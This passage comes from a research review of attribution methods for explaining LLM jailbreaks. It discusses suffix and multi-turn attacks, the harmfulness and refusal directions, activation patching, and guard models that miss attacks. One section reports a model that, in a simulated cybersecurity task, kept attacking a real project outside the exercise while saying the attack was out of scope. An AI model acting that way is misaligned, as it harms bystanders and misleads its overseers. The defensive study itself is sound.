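
The 75% figure is the share of prompts that a filter flagged, while the 5% figure is the share of replies that a judge model considered harmful, so comparing them does not show that SHAP works better on the answering model. Djema and colleagues suggest that where one applies attribution matters more than which method one uses, but the two experiments have different criteria for success. The filter experiment succeeds only if the remaining text still looks harmful. The other experiment also succeeds if the deletion destroys the harmful request, and the judge's instructions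 counted nonsensical and empty replies as harmless.

To separate features that affect only the detector from those that cause harm, Djema and colleagues would have needed to measure the filter's score and the harmfulness of the reply on the same shortened prompts. They would also have needed a control with random deletions, like the random damping that Hu and colleagues included, and ordinary prompts to show how much the deletions damage useful answers. They report neither, and they acknowledge that they tested only one type of attack.

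One of their supporting figures also seems to be misdescribed. They report that the top 5% of tokens in SHAP's ranking included all 20 appended tokens. That would require a prompt of at least 400 tokens, but these prompts were short requests with 20 tokens added. The figure may instead be the share of top-ranked tokens that came from the attack. That would explain why it falls as the list gets longer, since the share of appended tokens found cannot fall.

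### Models that begin with "Okay"

Any method that relies on the opening of a reply is harder to apply to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the vast majority of replies to harmful requests began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", including replies that ended in a refusal.

Yang and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to find which prompt tokens were responsible for this opening. For reasoning models, the target was the raw score of "Okay" minus that of "Sorry". For ordinary chat models from the same families, it was the reverse. They sorted the prompt's tokens into harmful ones, which name the dangerous subject, and structural ones, such as instruction verbs and line breaks, and computed two measures:

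- **Peak structural dominance** is the highest score of any structural token divided by the highest score of any harmful token.
- **First harmful rank** is the position of the highest-scoring harmful token when all tokens are in order of score, so 1 means that it comes first.

| Model | Dominance, prompts refused | Dominance, prompts answered | Rank, prompts refused | Rank, prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
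| Ordinary | 1.87 | 2.19 | 5.32 | 5.63 |
| Reasoning | 3.28 | 3.50 | 4.38 | 3.72 |

"Refused" and "answered" describe what the reasoning model eventually did. Yang and colleagues conclude that structural tokens drive the "Okay" and that the model effectively does not detect the harmful subject when it produces that word.

The table supports only part of this. Structural tokens did get the highest scores, but the ratio is also above 1 for ordinary models, which refuse harmful requests much more reliably. The harmful word also ranked higher in the reasoning models than in the ordinary ones, and highest on the prompts that the reasoning models went on to answer. If the reasoning models failed because they missed the harmful word, we would expect it to rank lower in both comparisons.

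The two measures can disagree because a single very large structural score raises the ratio without affecting the harmful word's rank. Suppose the harmful word scores 1 in both models. In one model, four structural tokens score 1.9, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2, so the ratio is 1.9 and the harmful word ranks fifth. In the other, they score 3.3, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the ratio is 3.3 and the harmful word ranks second.

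The difference in dominance between answered and refused prompts is also weak evidence about the reasoning models. It rose by 0.22 in those models and 0.32 in the ordinary ones, so it may reflect the wording of the prompts.

The reversed targets also reverse the sign of every score, because Integrated Gradients is linear. A harmful word that pushes towards "Sorry" gets a positive score in an ordinary model and a negative one in a reasoning model, even if its effect is the same in both. The definitions do not mention absolute values, which would avoid this problem but hide whether a word pushed towards "Okay" or "Sorry".

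The same paper has better evidence that the opening matters. When Yang and colleagues forced the reply to begin with a single safety-related word, harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in one reasoning model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in another. The first word therefore affects how often the answer is harmful, but this doesn't show that the prompt tokens that lead the model to say "Okay" cause harm, since "Okay" also precedes refusals.

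### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

If compliance and harm are different targets, it would help to know whether a model represents them separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for an answer in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A direction in this space is the difference between two averages:

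$$v\propto\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}$$

Zhao and colleagues compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template, the fixed markers that follow the request and signal the model's turn to reply. At the first position, the states clustered by whether the request was harmful, and at the second, by whether the model would refuse. A harmful request that the model accepted was therefore grouped with other harmful requests at the first position and with other accepted requests at the second.

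Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the hidden states of a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so we cannot distinguish the directions by refusals alone. Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for harmless requests. It switched to "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, but generally still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction.

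This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, since "Certainly" is not a refusal. The result for the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues say that direction makes the model produce words of refusal, and "No" is such a word, so the model might have kept answering "No" whether or not its assessment of the request changed.

Given this separation, attribution could target how far a hidden state points in the harmfulness direction. This score is differentiable and needs no human labels or judge model. Used as a detector, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. Attributing both the score and refusal to the prompt's tokens, then comparing the results, would be a version of the two-target comparison inside one model.

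But a jailbreak can distort the harmfulness signal as well. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B for three types of successful attack:

| Type of attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

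For the reworded requests, attributing the harmfulness signal would explain an assessment that was already wrong. Those attacks also succeeded even though the refusal signal was present, so neither signal at the layer in the table fully predicts what the model will do.

The two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and almost at right angles by layer 27, so they can be separated only in some layers. The harmfulness signal returned once the model had begun a harmful reply, although more weakly for requests disguised as code. A signal from the reply may therefore be a better proxy for harm than one from the prompt.

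### Restoring a refusal with a few changes

A jailbreak usually has a plainly worded counterpart that the model refuses. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) present LOCA, a method that searches for the fewest changes to the jailbreak's hidden states that make the model refuse. Each change uses activation patching to replace part of one token's hidden state with the corresponding part from the refused counterpart.

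To keep the changes interpretable, LOCA patches only along directions from a sparse autoencoder, each of which tends to respond to a recognizable kind of text. Trying every combination of token and direction would take too long, so it estimates the effect of patching token $i$ along direction $v$:

$$d(i,v)=\bigl[\nabla_{h_i}\mathrm{KL}(p_o\,\|\,p_j)\cdot v\bigr]\;\bigl[(h^{o}_{m(i)}-h_i)\cdot v\bigr]$$

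Here $p_o$ and $p_j$ are the model's probabilities for its first word after the original request and after the jailbreak, and KL measures how far apart they are. The hidden state of token $i$ in the jailbreak is $h_i$, and $h^{o}_{m(i)}$ is that of the matching token in the original request. The formula multiplies a gradient by a distance from a reference, so it resembles gradient times input, but it uses hidden states instead of the input and takes a refused request as the baseline.

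LOCA makes the change with the most negative estimate, which should bring the two sets of probabilities closest together. It then recalculates all the estimates and repeats. On Llama-3.1-8B, an average of six to eight changes in an early layer restored the refusal. The average was about nine for Gemma-3-27B, ten for Qwen-3-8B and twelve for Gemma-2-2B, generally in later layers. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes.

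The older methods average the gradient over all tokens and choose all the changes at once, whereas LOCA scores each token separately and takes earlier changes into account. LOCA did worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed these two differences, which suggests that they explain its advantage. The comparison slightly disadvantages the older methods, since Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them to a task they were not designed for.

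"Refusal" here means that the model's most likely first word matches the first word of its original refusal. This is usually a reasonable shortcut, but in 10% of the Llama cases the successful jailbreak already produced the same first word. Some of those replies begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. Kumar and Ahuja therefore also had a judge model rate full replies for 50 Llama cases, after 20 changes each. LOCA again did better than the other methods.

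In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's request, with no clear preference between words and punctuation. By the middle layers, more of its changes were to chat-template tokens and punctuation. Kumar and Ahuja count every template token as punctuation, so the two trends partly overlap.

The template can be important in the middle layers without having caused the jailbreak to succeed. Its tokens are the same in every prompt, but by the middle of the network their hidden states contain information from the request. Attributions to the input and to a middle layer can therefore give high scores to different tokens and both be right. If the baseline for Integrated Gradients is a refused request in the same template, the template tokens get a score of exactly zero, because their input embeddings do not change.

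*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) excludes template tokens from its attributions because they have no meaning of their own. This makes sense when comparing the content of two prompts, but it could hide part of the mechanism behind a refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing.

LOCA's explanations also need to be read cautiously. In one example, a jailbreak gave the model a privileged persona, and two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One change strengthened a direction that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a direction that responds to harmless requests for computer code. This suggests that the persona made the request look like ordinary programming work. But in an early layer, for the same jailbreak, the last of five changes strengthened a direction associated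 with harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted it.

Matching the jailbreak's tokens with random tokens from the original, refused request worked about as well as matching them in order, so it seems to matter little which token supplies the replacement. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that most tokens in the refused request contain similar safety information. If so, a patch shows where the jailbreak lacked that information, but not that a particular word had lost its meaning.

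### When no single token is responsible

LOCA needs several changes for a typical jailbreak, which raises doubts about methods that score tokens one at a time. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK: a Comprehensive Causality Analysis Framework for Large Language Model Security*, tested this directly on successful jailbreaks. They replaced each token in turn with a neutral padding token, ran the model again and had GPT-4o judge whether the reply was harmful. They used 500 prompts with a suffix found by automated search and 500 fluent prompts that read like ordinary language. A jailbreak counted as still successful only if no single replacement stopped it:

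| Model | Searched suffix, still successful | Fluent prompt, still successful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.4% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% | 68.6% |

On Llama 2, the most influential token in the suffix attacks changed the verdict in about 70% of the prompts that contained it, compared with about 15% for the most influential token in the fluent prompts. Single-token scores can therefore find the cause of many suffix attacks, but they miss most of what makes a fluent jailbreak work. The promising SHAP results from Djema and colleagues come entirely from suffix attacks, which are the easier case.

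The scoring rule makes single tokens look more important than they are. If each replacement had a 1% chance of changing the verdict by accident, a prompt of 100 tokens would have a 63% chance of at least one such change. Accidental changes are more likely in longer prompts, and fluent jailbreaks can be long. One in Kumar and Ahuja's case study had more than 670 tokens. The verdicts on fluent prompts nevertheless changed less often, so the contrast between the two kinds of attack is probably real.

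When a replacement changes the verdict, it may have disabled the jailbreak or removed the dangerous detail from the request. Some of the highest-scoring tokens in the suffix attacks were chat-format markers, and replacing those may have disrupted the format the attacks relied on.

Replacing one part of a prompt at a time misses influence that is spread across many parts, because the remaining parts are enough to make the model comply. Leave-one-out failed for the same reason on the detector that either the content or the alarm word could trigger. Suppose a jailbreak has ten persuasive sentences and the model complies as long as at least seven remain. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0 and Shapley values give each 1/10, but neither result shows that removing any four sentences would restore the refusal.

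A yes-or-no verdict makes this worse because it hides any change too small to flip it. If each sentence also raises the log-probability of compliance a little, leave-one-out on the log-probability would give every sentence a positive score. LOCA also benefits from a graded target, since it can then measure progress towards a refusal before the first word changes. Scoring sentences or whole conversation turns instead of tokens may help too, if the persuasive effect of many small words is concentrated in a few of these larger units.

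## Attribution checked by replaying conversations

Some jailbreaks take a whole conversation in which no single message looks dangerous. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026) built a dataset of such conversations, MTAG-Bench, and trained a model called MTAG-Probe to highlight the user's words that led to the unsafe outcome. To test the highlights, they deleted the highlighted words and had the language model answer again. In a separate experiment, they had guard models judge the edited text.

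### Labels from replayed conversations

MTAG-Bench contains 4,167 conversations, almost all of them synthetic. The main part has 1,217 conversations in which a model ended up helping with something unsafe and 1,217 harmless ones, with about nine user messages each. Another 1,146 are only for training the detector, and 587 are harmless conversations designed to look suspicious.

Each unsafe conversation in the main part has a benign twin with a similar scenario but a safe goal. The two often share vocabulary, so training on both should make a model less likely to rely on alarming words.

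To find out which passages mattered, Subramanian and colleagues replaced one user message, or one passage within it, with neutral text. They kept the user's other messages, had the model write its replies again, and had a judge model score how unsafe the result was. With $U$ as that score,

$$\Delta=U(\text{original})-U(\text{passage replaced})$$

A drop in the score of at least 0.40 counts as strong evidence that the passage contributed to the harm, and a drop between 0.25 and 0.40 counts as weak evidence. The researchers used some passages that changed the score by less than 0.15 as negative examples. They discarded any trial in which replaying the unedited conversation did not exactly reproduce the original, so random variation between runs should not create false labels.

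This method is leave-one-out applied to a harm proxy, except that it replaces the part being tested instead of deleting it. The proxy is better than the compliant opening that Token Highlighter uses, because the judge evaluates the model's actual response.

But in 579 of the 1,217 unsafe conversations, no single passage lowered the score enough to count, perhaps because several passages shared the influence. Some of those conversations may not have been unsafe. Two people reviewed the unsafe conversations in the test set, and both judged the outcome at least partly unsafe in 84.2% of those with a strongly supported passage, compared with 41.9% of those without a supported one.

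Replaying a conversation for every passage is slow, so MTAG-Probe learns to predict the results from the text. It encodes each message separately, then combines information across the conversation. It outputs a probability that the conversation is unsafe, a score for each user message, and a score for each token in those messages.

The probe doesn't use the internals of the answering model or the guard, so it can't faithfully explain, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, either one's calculations. Its scores are better understood as estimates of an attribution of $H$. Replay is the kind of direct query that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and MTAG-Probe is meant to extend replay's results to conversations that nobody has replayed.

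### Finding the right messages

Subramanian and colleagues compared the probe with two simpler options. They asked the model that had given the unsafe reply to identify the responsible messages and passages, and they asked a judge model the same question. The table covers the 250 test conversations for which both models gave usable answers:

| Method | Turn F1 | Span F1 | Top message correct | False attribution |
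|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 63.6 | 91.5 | 85.0% | 28.7% |
| Answering model's own account | 35.6 | 75.6 | 59.0% | 99.3% |
| Judge model | 39.5 | 71.5 | 83.0% | 94.7% |

Turn F1 measures how well the messages the method picked out match the labels, and span F1 does the same for passages. False attribution is the share of conversations that have no labelled evidence but in which the method still picked out a message.

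The span scores are less impressive than they look, and turn F1 is more informative. In a similar set of test conversations, 82.4% of the scored characters were evidence, so highlighting everything would give a span F1 of about 90.

The judge model ranked messages about as well as the probe, with an average precision of 93.1 against 92.7 (100 is a perfect ranking). Its main problem was that it nearly always flagged at least one message, even in a harmless conversation. The question may have encouraged this by asking the model to find evidence, which implies that there is some.

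Some of the attributions counted as false may be correct. Of the 354 test conversations with usable labels, 237 have no labelled evidence, and at least 55 of those come from the unsafe half of the dataset. If several messages jointly caused the harm in one of these unsafe conversations, the labels would be wrong to show no evidence, and a highlighted message might be a correct attribution.

The probe also beat two gradient methods, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, applied to the answering model. Their target was the log-likelihood of the model's first unsafe reply:

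| Method | Average precision for messages | Top message correct | Separation of evidence from other text (50 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 91.5 | 83.5% | 94.4 |
| Gradient times input | 83.1 | 71.6% | 51.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 76.0 | 49.5% | 53.3 |

Gradient times input was fairly good at finding the right message, but neither gradient method was much better than chance at finding the evidence character by character. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on hundreds of conversations labelled in the same way as the test set. The gradient methods also measured something different, namely what made one particular reply more likely. A word can do that by setting the reply's subject or style, without making the reply more harmful.

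### Models' accounts of their own failures

The answering models in this test, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, are old, so their poor accounts of their own failures are weak evidence about current models, but newer models have similar problems. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models, only a few of which explain their verdicts. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, the best of these few at citing evidence, had an F1 of 88.3 when judging whether prompts were safe, but scored only 11.7 on a similar scale for how well its evidence overlapped with the reference passages. Other language models chose most of those passages, and an explanation in the guard's own words would probably lose points even if it described the right passage. The low score therefore shows that these guards quote evidence badly, but it does not show that they relied on something else.

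Replaying a conversation tests a model's statements about itself more directly. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the task with simulated tools, starting from edited summaries of the model's earlier work. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the model was on the real internet.

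With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

The 16 edits changed the model's answers but not its behaviour, so if we treat the answers as a detector, the edits behaved like detector-only features. Someone who only questioned the model would have concluded that the added information prevented the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found this kind of gap between answers and behaviour in six of the seven models they compared, although only in simulated cybersecurity tasks.

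Models' explanations of their own behavior have some value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that other models predict a model's answers to changed questions more accurately when they can read its explanation. But explanations can improve predictions on average and still be wrong about a particular failure. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter test, asking a model to make a small edit to its input that would change its answer, then checking whether the answer changes. A developer could similarly test a model's explanation of a jailbreak by replaying the conversation without the messages the model identified as the cause.

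### Deleting the highlighted words

For the test on guards, Subramanian and colleagues used conversations from *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), in which Husieva and Alvarez ran three automated attack methods against three small language models. They deleted the 15% of user words that the probe scored highest and checked whether the guard's verdict changed from unsafe to safe. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random words, or the words that ranked highest on a list of alarming terms.

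For the test on behaviour, they made the same kinds of deletion in the 182 unsafe test conversations of MTAG-Bench. The original model then rewrote its replies from the first edited message onwards, and two judge models rated the results. The table counts only conversations that were unsafe before the deletion, according to the guard or judge in question:

| What became safe | Conversations | MTAG-Probe's words | Random words | Alarming words |
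|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict of Llama Guard 3 | 926 | 50.6% | 17.7% | 7.2% |
| Verdict of ShieldGemma, a guard from Google | 1,029 | 28.7% | 15.2% | 7.0% |
| Final reply, according to the judge used to build the dataset | 99 | 84.3% | 49.5% | 33.5% |
| Final reply, according to an independent judge | 51 | 84.3% | 43.1% | 39.9% |

In a conversation with nine user messages, 15% of the words is more than one message of average length. The probe can therefore delete an entire dangerous request, which would very likely have an effect.

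Deleting random words made the final reply safe almost half the time. This may be partly because damaged messages are hard to answer, but the way the test selects conversations could also contribute. Suppose a conversation leads to an unsafe reply in 60% of runs. The test includes it only when the unedited run is unsafe, and the model then generates a new reply after any edit. Even a deletion with no effect would appear to make the reply safe about 40% of the time.

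The advantage over random deletion is therefore a better measure than the 84.3%. It was still large, at 35 percentage points with one judge (95% confidence interval 24 to 46) and 41 with the other (24 to 57).

Choosing the right messages seems to matter more than choosing the right words within them. Deleting the passages the probe selected changed 48.4% of the verdicts of the probe's own detector to safe. Deleting passages at random places in the same messages changed 44.0%, and deleting words only from the user's last message changed 2.2%. Husieva and Alvarez likewise found that a model's hidden states separate harmful conversations from harmless ones better with the full history than with the latest message alone.

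The comparison with alarming words is weaker than it looks because many of these conversations contain few such words, and the procedure then makes up the number with other words in a fixed order. A more convincing test prevented the probe from deleting any word on the list of alarming words. Its deletions still changed 46.2% of its own detector's verdicts, so its effect does not depend much on those words.

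### Good detection without good attribution

Subramanian and colleagues also trained variants of the probe with parts removed. Detection is the average precision with which a variant separates unsafe conversations from harmless ones:

| Variant | Detection | Turn F1 | Verdicts changed by deleting 15% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 94.5 | 61.9 | 48.4% |
| No comparison across messages | 97.5 | 50.6 | 17.0% |
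| Trained for detection only | 96.3 | 6.8 | 4.9% |

The detection-only variant was slightly better than the full model at recognizing unsafe conversations, but deleting its highest-scoring words changed very few verdicts. This is partly because the scores came from the attribution outputs, which had not been trained in this variant, so they were unlikely to be informative. Leaving out one message at a time and using the full model's detector to rank the messages changed 36.8% of verdicts, so the detection-only result doesn't show that a method such as leave-one-out would fail on a good detector.

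The variant without comparison across messages is stronger evidence because its attribution outputs were trained. It had the best detection of the three, but deleting the words it chose had much less effect than deleting those the full model chose. However, each variant appears to be scored on its own verdicts. If a detector finds signs of danger in many messages, deleting 15% of the words may not change its verdict even if the attribution is correct. The table also reports only one training run per variant.

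Matching the labels did not guarantee an effect on verdicts either. During development, another design matched the labelled messages and passages better than the one the researchers chose, but its deletions changed only 9.9% of verdicts, compared with 41.2% for the chosen design. The researchers considered these effects when choosing the design, which slightly inflates the probe's results on its own detector. The tests with separate guards did not influence the choice.

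### Suspicious but harmless conversations

The probe did much worse on the 587 harmless conversations that looked suspicious. It raised a false alarm in 42.2% of them by highlighting at least one message. The false alarm rate was 37.1% for the list of alarming words, 81.6% for the judge model and 93.9% for the answering models.

A developer could reduce these errors by showing highlights only when the probe's detector also flags the conversation as unsafe. The detector flagged 20.4% of the 587 conversations, so at most that share could receive false attributions. But it missed 21.4% of the unsafe test conversations, so the developer would get no highlights for those.

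Subramanian and colleagues also found problems when they paraphrased the user's messages. Turn F1 fell from 61.9 to 46.9, and the correlation between the old and new message scores was only 0.42. If the paraphrases kept the meaning, the probe must be reacting partly to wording, so it may have learned shortcuts. But the researchers reused the old evidence labels for the paraphrased conversations. A jailbreak's success can depend on its wording, so some of the new scores may have been right even where they disagreed with those labels.

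The synthetic training data may be a more serious limit. The probe's detector recognized only 16.8% of 537 attacks from MHJ, a collection of jailbreaks written by people, while Llama Guard recognized 35.2%. The probe's highlights could still be good on such conversations, but the published deletion tests don't cover them. The models that produced the unsafe replies were also small by current standards, and evidence that explains their failures may not explain those of a stronger model.

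### Judges and guards that disagree

All of these results depend on judge models and guards, which often disagreed. Before any deletion, one judge labeled the final reply unsafe in 99 of the 182 replayed test conversations, and the other in only 51. The probe's success rate was 84.3% with both judges, so the main finding does not depend on the choice of judge, though both could be wrong in the same way.

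*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels of replies to harmful requests, most of them made under attack. On average, the judges were only slightly better than chance. For some kinds of request, they agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. The sample was unusually hard because it included only replies that another automatic judge had already rated harmful, which excluded most plain refusals, and those are easy to judge. *ShallowDefend* (2026), on defending models in long conversations, found only moderate correlations between judges and warns against relying on one judge's success rates.

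The two guards' results differed even more. Husieva and Alvarez's collection includes 8,057 conversations labelled harmful. Llama Guard flagged 926 of them and ShieldGemma flagged 1,029. Of the 1,700 conversations that at least one guard flagged, both flagged only 255. Neither flagged the other 6,357.

The deletion results for the two guards therefore describe largely different conversations, so the difference between 50.6% and 28.7% could come from either the guards or the conversations. The results also leave out most of the harmful conversations, because deletion can change a verdict to "safe" only if the guard flagged the conversation in the first place. Replay can show what caused the harm even in a conversation that every guard missed.

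### Evidence that moves both targets

MTAG-Probe appears to find passages that affect both $H$ and $D$. This makes sense because it was trained on changes in harm, and a reasonably good guard responds to harm. It was not designed to find detector-only features, and the results do not isolate any.

The tests on guards and on behaviour also used different conversations, so they do not show that any particular passage affected both. Suppose both rates applied to the same 100 conversations, so that 84 final replies and 51 Llama Guard verdicts became safe. Both the reply and the verdict would then become safe in at least 35 conversations. In as many as 16, the verdict could become safe while the reply remained harmful, meaning that the deleted words affected only the detector.

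The guards also judged the edited conversations with the model's old replies still in place. A guard could therefore change its verdict to safe even though an old reply still contained dangerous instructions. The published figures do not separate these mistakes from correct changes of verdict.

Subramanian and colleagues could separate them by running the guards on the replayed conversations and reporting the two results together. A developer looking for detector-only features could also find the words that most affect the guard's verdict and check which of them MTAG-Probe scores low. Those words would be plausible candidates, because training on the benign twins should have lowered the probe's scores for alarming words that don't lead to harm. But a low score could also mean that the probe missed a real cause, so the developer would still need to replay the conversation without each word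 and have someone check whether the reply was just as harmful.
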